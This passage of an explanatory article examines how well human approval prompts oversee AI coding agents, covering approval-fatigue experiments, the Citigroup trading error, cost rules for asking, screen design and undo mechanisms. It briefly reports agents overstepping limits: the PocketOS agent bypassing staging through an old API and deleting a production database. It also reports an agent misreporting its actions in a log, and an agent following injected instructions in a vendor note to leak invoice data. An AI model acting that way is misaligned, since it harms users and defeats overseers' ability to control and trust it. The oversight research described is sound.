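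Lack of knowledge can't explain the decline, because when the experiment ended, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones. Convenience may explain part of it, since a student who refused an app had to find another. But both groups faced the same inconvenience, and the researchers assigned students to them at random, so the gap between 55 and 76 per cent probably comes from a difference in attention.

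### The swapped command

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on approval prompts for an agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

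Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind Auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that the classifier let through.

Growing fatigue explains only part of this result, because about 83 per cent of the testers approved the command even when it came early in the session. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared.

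The evidence for the decline is also weaker than the evidence for the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have worked faster and read less from the start. Anthropic's article does not give the number of testers behind either percentage.

A larger problem is that the testers had no stake in the code, because it was not from their own projects. They could also reasonably have assumed that nobody would let a study do real damage. Some may therefore have approved the command because they judged it harmless in that setting, which would not be a slip. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

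Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures in the announcement that made automated review the default. An outside vendor collected the data, but the article does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

How often people stop such actions depends heavily on the conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60 per cent of those seven. They saw far fewer prompts than many of Anthropic's testers and should have refused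 more than a third of them, so approving had little chance to become automatic. They had also just practised judging examples of each kind of action.

The best evidence on people with a real stake in the code comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review over the same span.

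Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. Two findings count against improved agents as the explanation. Approvals rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, and reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient towards most of them by similar amounts. However, reviewing a finished change is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt.

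### Why people refuse plans more often than prompts

Anthropic also reports that in real work, Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before it starts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people check plans more closely.

That may be true, but the two rates measure different decisions. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do and how. The operator may reject it without seeing any danger, because she prefers another approach, has thought of a new requirement or wants a clearer explanation. A permission prompt usually concerns one small step in work she has already requested, so she has much less to disagree with.

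A low refusal rate also doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If only 3 per cent of prompts should have been refused, a perfect reviewer would refuse 3 per cent. To measure scrutiny, a team has to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

### Citigroup's mistaken trade

In a well-documented case from finance, which didn't involve an AI agent, someone made a slip and then clicked through the warnings about it. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account.

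On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the order's value and another for its quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created an order to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

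The trader checked the order, but looked only at the field that normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader had in mind. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override the soft warnings but not the hard blocks mixed in with them. The soft warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the value "cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list. A "Final Trade Confirmation" then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

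The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures, which do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248bn | $196bn |
| Final confirmation by the trader | Nothing | $196bn |
| Orders the execution system did not accept | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163bn | $24.6bn |

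The trader cancelled the order at 09:10 after noticing an unexpected position in a separate risk system. The execution system had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by then because it was selling them in small portions. The desk monitoring trades that morning, which was covering for absent colleagues, had received 284 alerts about large orders and had not escalated them. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, for failings in its controls that went beyond this incident.

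Using the wrong field was a slip. The two clicks that followed look like habitual approval, and the PRA notes that traders could "click through" the warnings with ease. But neither notice records what the trader was thinking, and the trader may have dismissed the warnings because they had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm the order.

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the order, even though the trader hadn't noticed anything wrong. A hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and the London desk added one of $4 billion eleven days after the trade.

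### When more prompts let more harm through

If each prompt makes the next one less effective, asking about everything could be worse than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, runs those below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, follows this formula:

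```
r(l) = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, l - C))
```

Here *l* is the number of actions the reviewer has handled and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches a floor of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 50, reliability is 80 per cent after 60 reviews and reaches the floor after 90.

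A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sends it to the reviewer or because the reviewer approves it. With a reviewer capacity of 50, the best result was 22 per cent of dangerous actions getting through, when the guard sent 72 per cent of all actions. When the guard sent every action, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, because each harmless action used up some of the reviewer's capacity before the next dangerous one arrived.

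**The fatigue curve is an assumption.** Turan chose its shape and numbers without fitting them to any real reviewer, and acknowledges that the peak in safety below full escalation follows directly from that choice. The simulation shows that such a peak is possible, but a team cannot use the 72 per cent as a target. The simulated reviewer starts perfect and never catches less than 20 per cent, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent early in a session. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break, which Vance and colleagues observed.

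Another simulation, in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), also assumes that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. It compares policies for deciding when to ask, and their ranking depends on how strong this fatigue effect is assumed to be. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

Yan's experiment with real people supports that caution. One group set rules in advance for kinds of action, such as spending and deleting, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. This group let through about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with about 40 per cent in the group that approved every action separately. Of the 148 such actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. Cutting prompts by more than a third therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, though the reduction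 may not have caused the worse ones, because the two designs also differed in other ways.

### Telling three causes apart

An operator may approve a harmful action out of habit, because the prompt doesn't show what the action would do, or because she lacks the time or knowledge to judge it. The log looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. To find the cause, a team could try showing her the same prompt later, on its own and without time pressure, and asking what the action would do. Knowing the outcome could distort her answer, so colleagues who haven't heard about the incident should take the test too.

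| Cause | Likely result of the test | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She sees the danger at once | How often and in what form the harness asks |
| Hidden effect | She sees it only after learning which database and how many rows the action affects | What the prompt shows |
| Too little time or knowledge | She still cannot tell, or needs an hour to find out | Who decides, and how long they have |

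Approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in the products they surveyed show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so an operator could read the line carefully and still learn nothing about the risk.

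Lack of time or knowledge is harder to fix with a better screen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed scientists testing agents in a biology laboratory. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off, but it measured a single fly and used the result for the whole group. The figures happened to be close to the correct ones, so the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Someone who did not know the laboratory's method could easily have approved those steps. Passi and Singh also describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few operators would read that much before approving an answer. Passi and Singh think developers often add a confirmation prompt because it is easier than building a usable account of what the agent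 has done.

One incident can have more than one cause. Citigroup's list of warnings hid the total value of the order, which is a display problem. But the final confirmation showed $196 billion, which any trader on the desk would have recognised as absurd, so better wording there probably wouldn't have helped much. In Grigorev's case, however, the hidden effect is enough to explain why he let "terraform destroy" run.

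## Choosing when to ask and what to show

Operators stop reading prompts when nearly all the actions they are asked to approve are harmless. A designer therefore has to decide which actions need a prompt, and make those prompts good enough for the operator to catch an error.

### A rule for asking

A prompt is worth showing when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking:

```
ask when  p × d × L > c
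```

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the operator catches a wrong action at the prompt, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the cost of asking. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) credits Eric Horvitz with earlier expected-utility models for single decisions of this kind.

Suppose one action in a thousand is wrong and the operator catches 13.6 per cent of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did. An approval prompt is then worth 0.001 × 0.136 × $50,000, or $6.80, if a wrong action would cost $50,000, and less than one cent if it would cost $50.

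Asking takes at least some of the operator's time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured a median decision time of 16.3 seconds at a conventional approval prompt. If the operator's time costs $100 an hour, each prompt costs 45 cents, which is worth paying to guard against the $50,000 loss but not the $50 one. The break-even loss is about $3,300, or more if the prompt interrupts her other work.

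A rough estimate of *p* is enough. Even if one in a thousand were ten times too high or too low, the harness should still ask about the $50,000 action and not about the $50 one. A team can estimate *p* for each kind of action by counting how often operators later reversed it.

| Situation | p | d | L | Worth of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine change to production | 0.001 | 0.136 | $50,000 | $6.80 |
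| Routine edit in a scratch folder | 0.001 | 0.136 | $50 | Under 1 cent |
| Instruction that fits two databases | 0.2 | 0.9 | $50 | $9.00 |
| Routine change to production, with a classifier also checking | 0.001 | 0.0057 | $50,000 | 28 cents |

The values of *p* and *d* for the ambiguous instruction are invented, but they show why a question can be worth asking even when little is at stake. The agent is quite likely to pick the wrong database, and the user can't answer "Which database do you mean?" by pressing "allow" out of habit.

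The classifier's row uses Anthropic's result that testers refused only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through. At that rate, adding an ordinary prompt to the classifier costs more than it saves, even with $50,000 at stake. A prompt adds more when the operator has information the classifier lacks, such as which database she meant.

Developers' preferences roughly fit the rule. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, where *L* is high. Fifty-seven per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, where *p* is high.

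But people who want prompts don't always read them closely. In the same survey, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that people review more closely when they have something concrete to check.

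The expected-cost rule doesn't account for whether a company could survive a loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a small company may not survive losing $1 million. For actions that could end the business, a team should set a fixed policy of always asking or keeping those actions out of the agent's scope.

### The cost to later prompts

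Each prompt also makes the operator slightly less likely to read later ones, so *c* should include the errors she will miss as a result.

In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts, or roughly 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Suppose ten later prompts each concern a $50,000 change. One extra prompt now reduces the value of each by 0.001 × 0.0024 × $50,000, which is 12 cents, or $1.20 for all ten. Asking about a $50 edit then costs $1.65 and prevents less than a cent of damage on average. The loss at which asking breaks even rises from about $3,300 to about $12,000.

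These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the two refusal rates came from different testers and because operators may recover after a break.

A harness can show fewer confirmation prompts by running low-risk actions without asking and by asking once about a batch of similar actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a policy on a platform for scientific computing. By default, its agents can read logs and documentation and change files in the user's own project without asking. They must always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

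### Timing checks in a long task

The asking rule deals with one action at a time. In a long task, each step may be harmless alone, but an early error can spoil everything that follows.

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When the agent had finished, participants compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they usually read through the steps from the start until they found the error (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the rest (redo).

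The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time for the rest of the task is:

```
T(i, j) = confirm(j)
        + P(no error up to j) × best time from j
        + sum over m = i+1 ... j of
            P(first error at m) × [ diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m)
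                                    + redo(m to j) + best time from m-1 ]
```

The model works backwards from the final step and finds the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. Each step can have its own error rate, so unreliable steps get more checks.

In the researchers' shopping task, the agent took eight steps of about 20 seconds each and got each step right 87.5 per cent of the time, so it completed the whole task correctly only 34 per cent of the time. If the agent makes an error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. An extra check after step 4 reduces this to three steps and 60 seconds, but saves no redo time if the error comes at step 7.

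Forty-eight people then tried both approaches in simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late.

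The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule beats a simpler one, such as a check every four steps. Six of each participant's seven trials also contained an error. If an agent gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, it completes an eight-step task correctly 96 per cent of the time, so intermediate checks would save much less.

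A more serious limit is that the model minimises time without accounting for irreversible harm. It assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. If step 3 deletes the customer database, a check after step 4 comes too late, even if that timing is the most efficient. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs to the model, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Until those changes are made, a team can use the model to time checks on work it can restore, and apply the asking rule before each step it cannot undo.

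Since early checks save the most, an agent with 50 similar files to edit could stop after the first one and show the result. Grigorev did something similar by accident when he interrupted the first "apply". The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of its finished code, according to Wang and colleagues.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested what a prompt should contain. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request gives no sign that sending the file would break the user's rule.

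Huang (2026) similarly argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user can approve 47 operations one by one without seeing where they lead.

The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, which made 960 decisions in all.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
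|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log (95 per cent credible interval, 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, 7 of 30 unsafe requests were approved on each screen.

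The richer screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. This matters more in practice than in the experiment, because nearly every real request is legitimate. If each needless refusal wastes five minutes and time costs $100 an hour, the 5.8-point increase between the first and last screens costs about 49 cents per prompt, and the extra reading time costs about 47 cents. The organised screen therefore costs about a dollar more each time it appears. With *p* at 0.001, its better catch rate would be worth $15.40 on a $50,000 change but less than two cents on a $50 edit.

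That calculation probably overstates how well all four screens work. People who know that half the requests may be malicious check more carefully than an operator on her fortieth routine prompt, so these catch rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 13.6 per cent. The ranking of the screens is more likely to hold in routine use than the percentages, but it still needs to be tested with rare errors.

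### What to put on the screen

The study's organised screen had four parts that a designer can reuse: the original instruction, the exact target, the combined effect and the evidence for it. For the engineer with two databases, the prompt might look like this:

```
You asked:  "Clean up the test database and delete anything
             older than a month."
Target:      PRODUCTION customers-db, logged in as billing-admin
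Effect:      Deletes 2,000,000 customer rows. The agent also turned
             off the nightly backup at 13:42.
Evidence:    Row count [open]   Backup change [open]

[Refuse]     [Delete from PRODUCTION]
```

Quoting her instruction word for word puts "test" directly above "PRODUCTION", so she doesn't have to remember what she typed. The line about the backup combines two actions that might each look acceptable alone. The links let her check the information in the prompt. If the harness can't determine the effect, the prompt should include that.

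As on the redesigned screen, the target and effect should not come from the model. Zhou and colleagues saw an activity list with the entry "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

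An action's effect can be difficult to work out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another, with a different build file, it deletes the source code and its history.

A system called Caper runs each command in a sandbox first, records what it changes, and sends a short report to an approver. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. On tasks that hid destructive code inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of cases with Caper and at least 35.3 per cent with each of the six existing systems compared. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. The approver was a language model, so the result doesn't show how well a person would use such a report.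 The sandbox also has no network access, because a rollback cannot retrieve data that has already been sent. For a remote database, the harness could instead count the rows a command would affect before asking for approval.

A better display may also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A team that tests a new prompt should count how many planted errors operators catch, because operators could become faster and more satisfied without catching more errors.

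### Binding approval to the exact action

A careful decision is wasted if the harness then runs a different action from the one the user approved. Suppose the engineer approves a deletion while her session is connected to the test database. Before the deletion runs, the agent reconnects to production to look something up. The command's text hasn't changed, so a harness that compares only the text will run the deletion on production.

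Hossain and colleagues recommend binding the approval to the action that the reviewer saw, and checking again if its details change. A harness could do this in three steps:

1. When it shows the prompt, it records the tool, the arguments, the target and the account. If the command runs a script, it also records a fingerprint of the script's contents.
2. It accepts the operator's approval for that record only, and only once.
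3. Immediately before execution, it compares the record with the current state. If anything differs, it cancels the approval and asks again.

The fingerprint matters for commands such as `python3 setup.py` because the agent could edit the script between the approval and the run. The account matters because the same command may fail under one login and delete everything under another.

Binding can also produce needless prompts. If a temporary file has a new name on every run, a strict comparison will trigger a new prompt each time for the same harmless action. The designer has to decide which details can change the effect and leave the others out of the comparison.

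### Making the operator supply the target

For the few actions that justify more effort, a prompt can include a forcing function, which blocks the action until the person does something they can't do out of habit. The best evidence comes from another hospital trial on orders placed for the wrong patient.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) compared two designs in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 order sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one design displayed the patient's name, gender and age when the clinician opened the order screen and let the clinician confirm them with a single click, while the other kept the order screen closed until the clinician entered the patient's initials, gender and age.

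Compared with no intervention, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16 per cent (odds ratio 0.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry reduced them by 40 per cent (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). The researchers used the same retract-and-reorder measure as the later trial of open records, so they too missed errors that nobody noticed. In an earlier phase, they checked 223 retract-and-reorder events and found that 170 were real wrong-patient orders.

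Re-entry may work in large part because it makes people pause at the right moment. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a later hospital project that required initials and a birth year. Near misses fell by 35 per cent, and some staff reported that they noticed the wrong patient before they had typed anything. Another group of emergency departments made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

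When errors are rare, pauses take up a lot of time for each error they prevent. NEJM Journal Watch puts the delay at 1.5 hours of physician time per error averted. In the asking rule, this is *c* divided by *p* × *d*, the loss at which a prompt breaks even. An hour and a half is a little time to spend preventing a dangerous drug order for the wrong patient, but a lot to spend preventing a duplicate blood test.

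An agent's harness could similarly require the operator to type the resource's name before a deletion, but the wording of the prompt matters a lot. If it reads "Type customers-db-production to continue", the operator can retype or paste the name without thinking about which database she meant. Even if the harness blocks pasting, an engineer who has typed "production" all morning can type it again from habit. Blocking paste also makes deletion harder for people who have difficulty typing.

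A better prompt hides the target and asks, "Which database do you want to delete from?" The harness compares the engineer's answer with the live connection. If she types "test" while connected to production, the harness stops the deletion. The check works because it compares the database she intends to delete from with the one the system is actually connected to.

The system should also ask about the result of the action, because a user who re-enters an input may repeat the error. Citigroup's trader typed 58 million into the quantity field and would probably have typed it there again. If the system had asked for the order's value in dollars, the answer of $58 million would not have matched the $444 billion order. An agent's harness could likewise ask the operator roughly how many rows she expects to delete, then compare her answer of "a few hundred" with the two million rows the command would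 delete.

Similar names weaken any check of this kind. Columbia University describes a neonatal unit that replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36 per cent in a before-and-after study. Databases called `customers-db-1` and `customers-db-2` are easy to confuse in the same way, and renaming one of them adds no time for the operator at each prompt.

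Re-entry may become less effective with practice. In the emergency department project, it added 6.2 seconds to each order session at first, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. They may have learned to type faster, or they may have begun to fill in the box without thinking. An agent's harness should ask for re-entry only before rare, high-stakes actions, so that the operator has little chance to form that habit.

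### A decision table

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The harness blocks some, runs the low-risk ones and sends the rest to an operator. To guard against slips, the designer should also consider how familiar the operator is with the action. Operators are less likely to misunderstand a familiar action, but more likely to approve it without reading.

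The table below combines reversibility, reach and familiarity. Its recommendations are inferences from the evidence above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Can the team undo it? | Reach | Familiar? | Example | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One project | Yes | Correct a typo in a tracked file | Runs it and logs it |
| Yes | One project | No | Convert 50 files to a new format | Runs the first, then shows the result |
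| Yes | Shared systems | Yes | Update the team's test branch | Runs it and notifies the operator |
| Yes | Shared systems | No | Change the team's build settings | Asks, and shows the effect |
| No | One project | Yes | Delete old temporary files | Asks once per batch, with a cap on quantity |
| No | One project | No | Delete an unfamiliar data folder | Asks, and shows the target and contents |
| No | Production or customers | Yes | Delete old customer records | Shows the full prompt and asks the operator to supply the target |
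| No | Production or customers | No | Restructure the live database | Does the same, and requires a second person |

If a team can make an action reversible, it moves up the table and may need no prompt at all.

The harness has to choose the row based on the actual target, because the operator's wording can suggest the wrong one. "Delete anything older than a month" might need no prompt on a test copy that the team can rebuild in minutes, but on production it needs the full prompt and the question about the target.

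## Making actions reversible

An approval prompt only helps if the operator notices an error before the agent acts, whereas undo lets her fix it afterwards, when she has more information. For example, an engineer who tells an agent to clean up what she thinks is the test database has no reason to doubt her instruction when she sends it. When customers report missing records a few minutes later, she immediately realizes her mistake.

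Undo suits slips because the person's intention was right, so a wrong result stands out. Someone with a false belief may find the same result satisfactory. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of hospital orders. In the few studies that asked, physicians told interviewers that they usually saw an error when they looked over the order after signing it. Such corrections are common. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at one large US health system withdrew 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within half an hour in a single year, though not all of those orders were errors.

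### Undo against warnings

Interface designer Aza Raskin argues in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, that warnings can't protect people from their own habits. People learn to dismiss a warning, and a louder one only makes them dismiss it faster. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name to delete it, but Raskin thinks this draws attention to the typing and away from the decision. Since errors will get through anyway, he argues, software should let people undo them. His model is Gmail, which offers an undo link right after a deletion and also keeps the message in the trash in case the user has second thoughts later.

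The argument against typed confirmation probably goes too far. In a hospital trial, requiring users to enter the patient's details prevented many wrong-patient orders. But most of the errors still got through, which supports the case for also providing undo.

Undo fails when nobody notices the error in time. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine when users noticed that an agent had misused their files, 10 per cent noticed only later and 8 per cent never did. Delegation makes late discovery more likely. A ten-second undo link works for someone watching the result of her own click, but an operator may not read the agent's report until twenty minutes after the deletion.

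### What can be reversed

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Grigorev's database did not meet the second condition, because only AWS could restore the snapshot.

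Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. The table simplifies their scheme and adds a group for actions that a harness can hold back.

| Group | Example | What the harness can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Edit to a private file | Save the old version and run the edit | Someone else changes the file before the undo |
| Reversible at a cost | Deletion of a database that has a backup | Ask first, and check that the backup exists | Hours of downtime; records newer than the backup are missing |
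| Delayable | Outgoing email | Hold it for a minute with a cancel button | Nobody looks during that minute |
| Irreversible | Disclosure of a secret | Block it, or ask first | The team can replace a leaked password, but readers have still seen it |

An action's name often isn't enough to tell which reversibility group it belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsent text and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain box, Safari did not, and none of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich text editor. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI model's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the two researchers' draft list, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A team should write down those assumptions next to each rating.

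Rewinding an agent can also mislead the operator. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a harness can always cut back, from its effects on the world, which may be permanent. If an agent deletes database rows and the operator rewinds the session to before the deletion, the conversation no longer shows it, but the rows are still gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects was rarer still.

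### Staging and snapshots

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that makes an agent's file changes reversible by staging them, which means holding them apart from the real files.

1. The agent's edits, deletions and renames go into separate storage. The agent sees the changed files, while the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed.
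3. If a change looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them if going back was the error.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net effect: the files added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user then commits the changes to the real files or abandons them. The agent can do neither.

Git, the version control program most developers already use, does not track files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

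Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a build or a code check, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and rolled it back in eight. In one of these eight, the code checker was a compiled program whose source the agent didn't have. The agent saw that two files had disappeared, found this unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot.

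In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But no people took part in the tests, so the results don't show how many users would have done so. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to spot in a project that small than in one with thousands of files.

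Staging did not hinder ordinary work. On the 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (98 per cent). The drop in interruptions on those tasks includes only permission requests, not the final review.

YoloFS can't unsend an email or restore a remote database, so it wouldn't have helped the engineer or Grigorev. It also can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it uses path rules to block such access beforehand.

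Remote services can offer their own staging. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows the differences before applying them. The PocketOS agent bypassed this by calling an older API directly. Database transactions apply a group of changes only on commit, but the agent's tool has to keep the transaction open until then. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that committed every update before returning, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse.

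### Soft deletion, delays and deletion protection

With soft deletion, a system hides deleted data and destroys it only after a set period. Railway already gave people 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume through the API. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to the API. A designer should check that undo covers every route to an action, starting with the ones agents use.

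The recovery steps need testing too. In a Railway forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user describes deleting the wrong database volume and then reattaching it to a service. The system listed the volume as ready, but it still had a deletion date and the user couldn't open it.

Keeping deleted data costs money, and Google Cloud says the cost depends mostly on how much a customer deletes. A company that has promised to destroy personal data promptly can't keep it for long.

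**Delayed execution** works for actions that nobody can reverse. For example, the harness queues an email, shows the operator the recipient and the text, and sends it after a minute unless the operator cancels. The operator's silence counts as consent, as it did when Grigorev's agent announced "terraform destroy". Delayed execution suits frequent actions that would do moderate harm, while those that could do serious harm should wait for the operator to answer. A delay can also hold up urgent messages. A "send now" button solves that, but operators may start pressing it by habit.

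**Deletion protection** blocks deletion until someone switches the protection off, so a single mistaken delete command does no damage. Grigorev has since turned it on in Terraform and AWS. It is only reliable if the agent's login doesn't have permission to switch it off.

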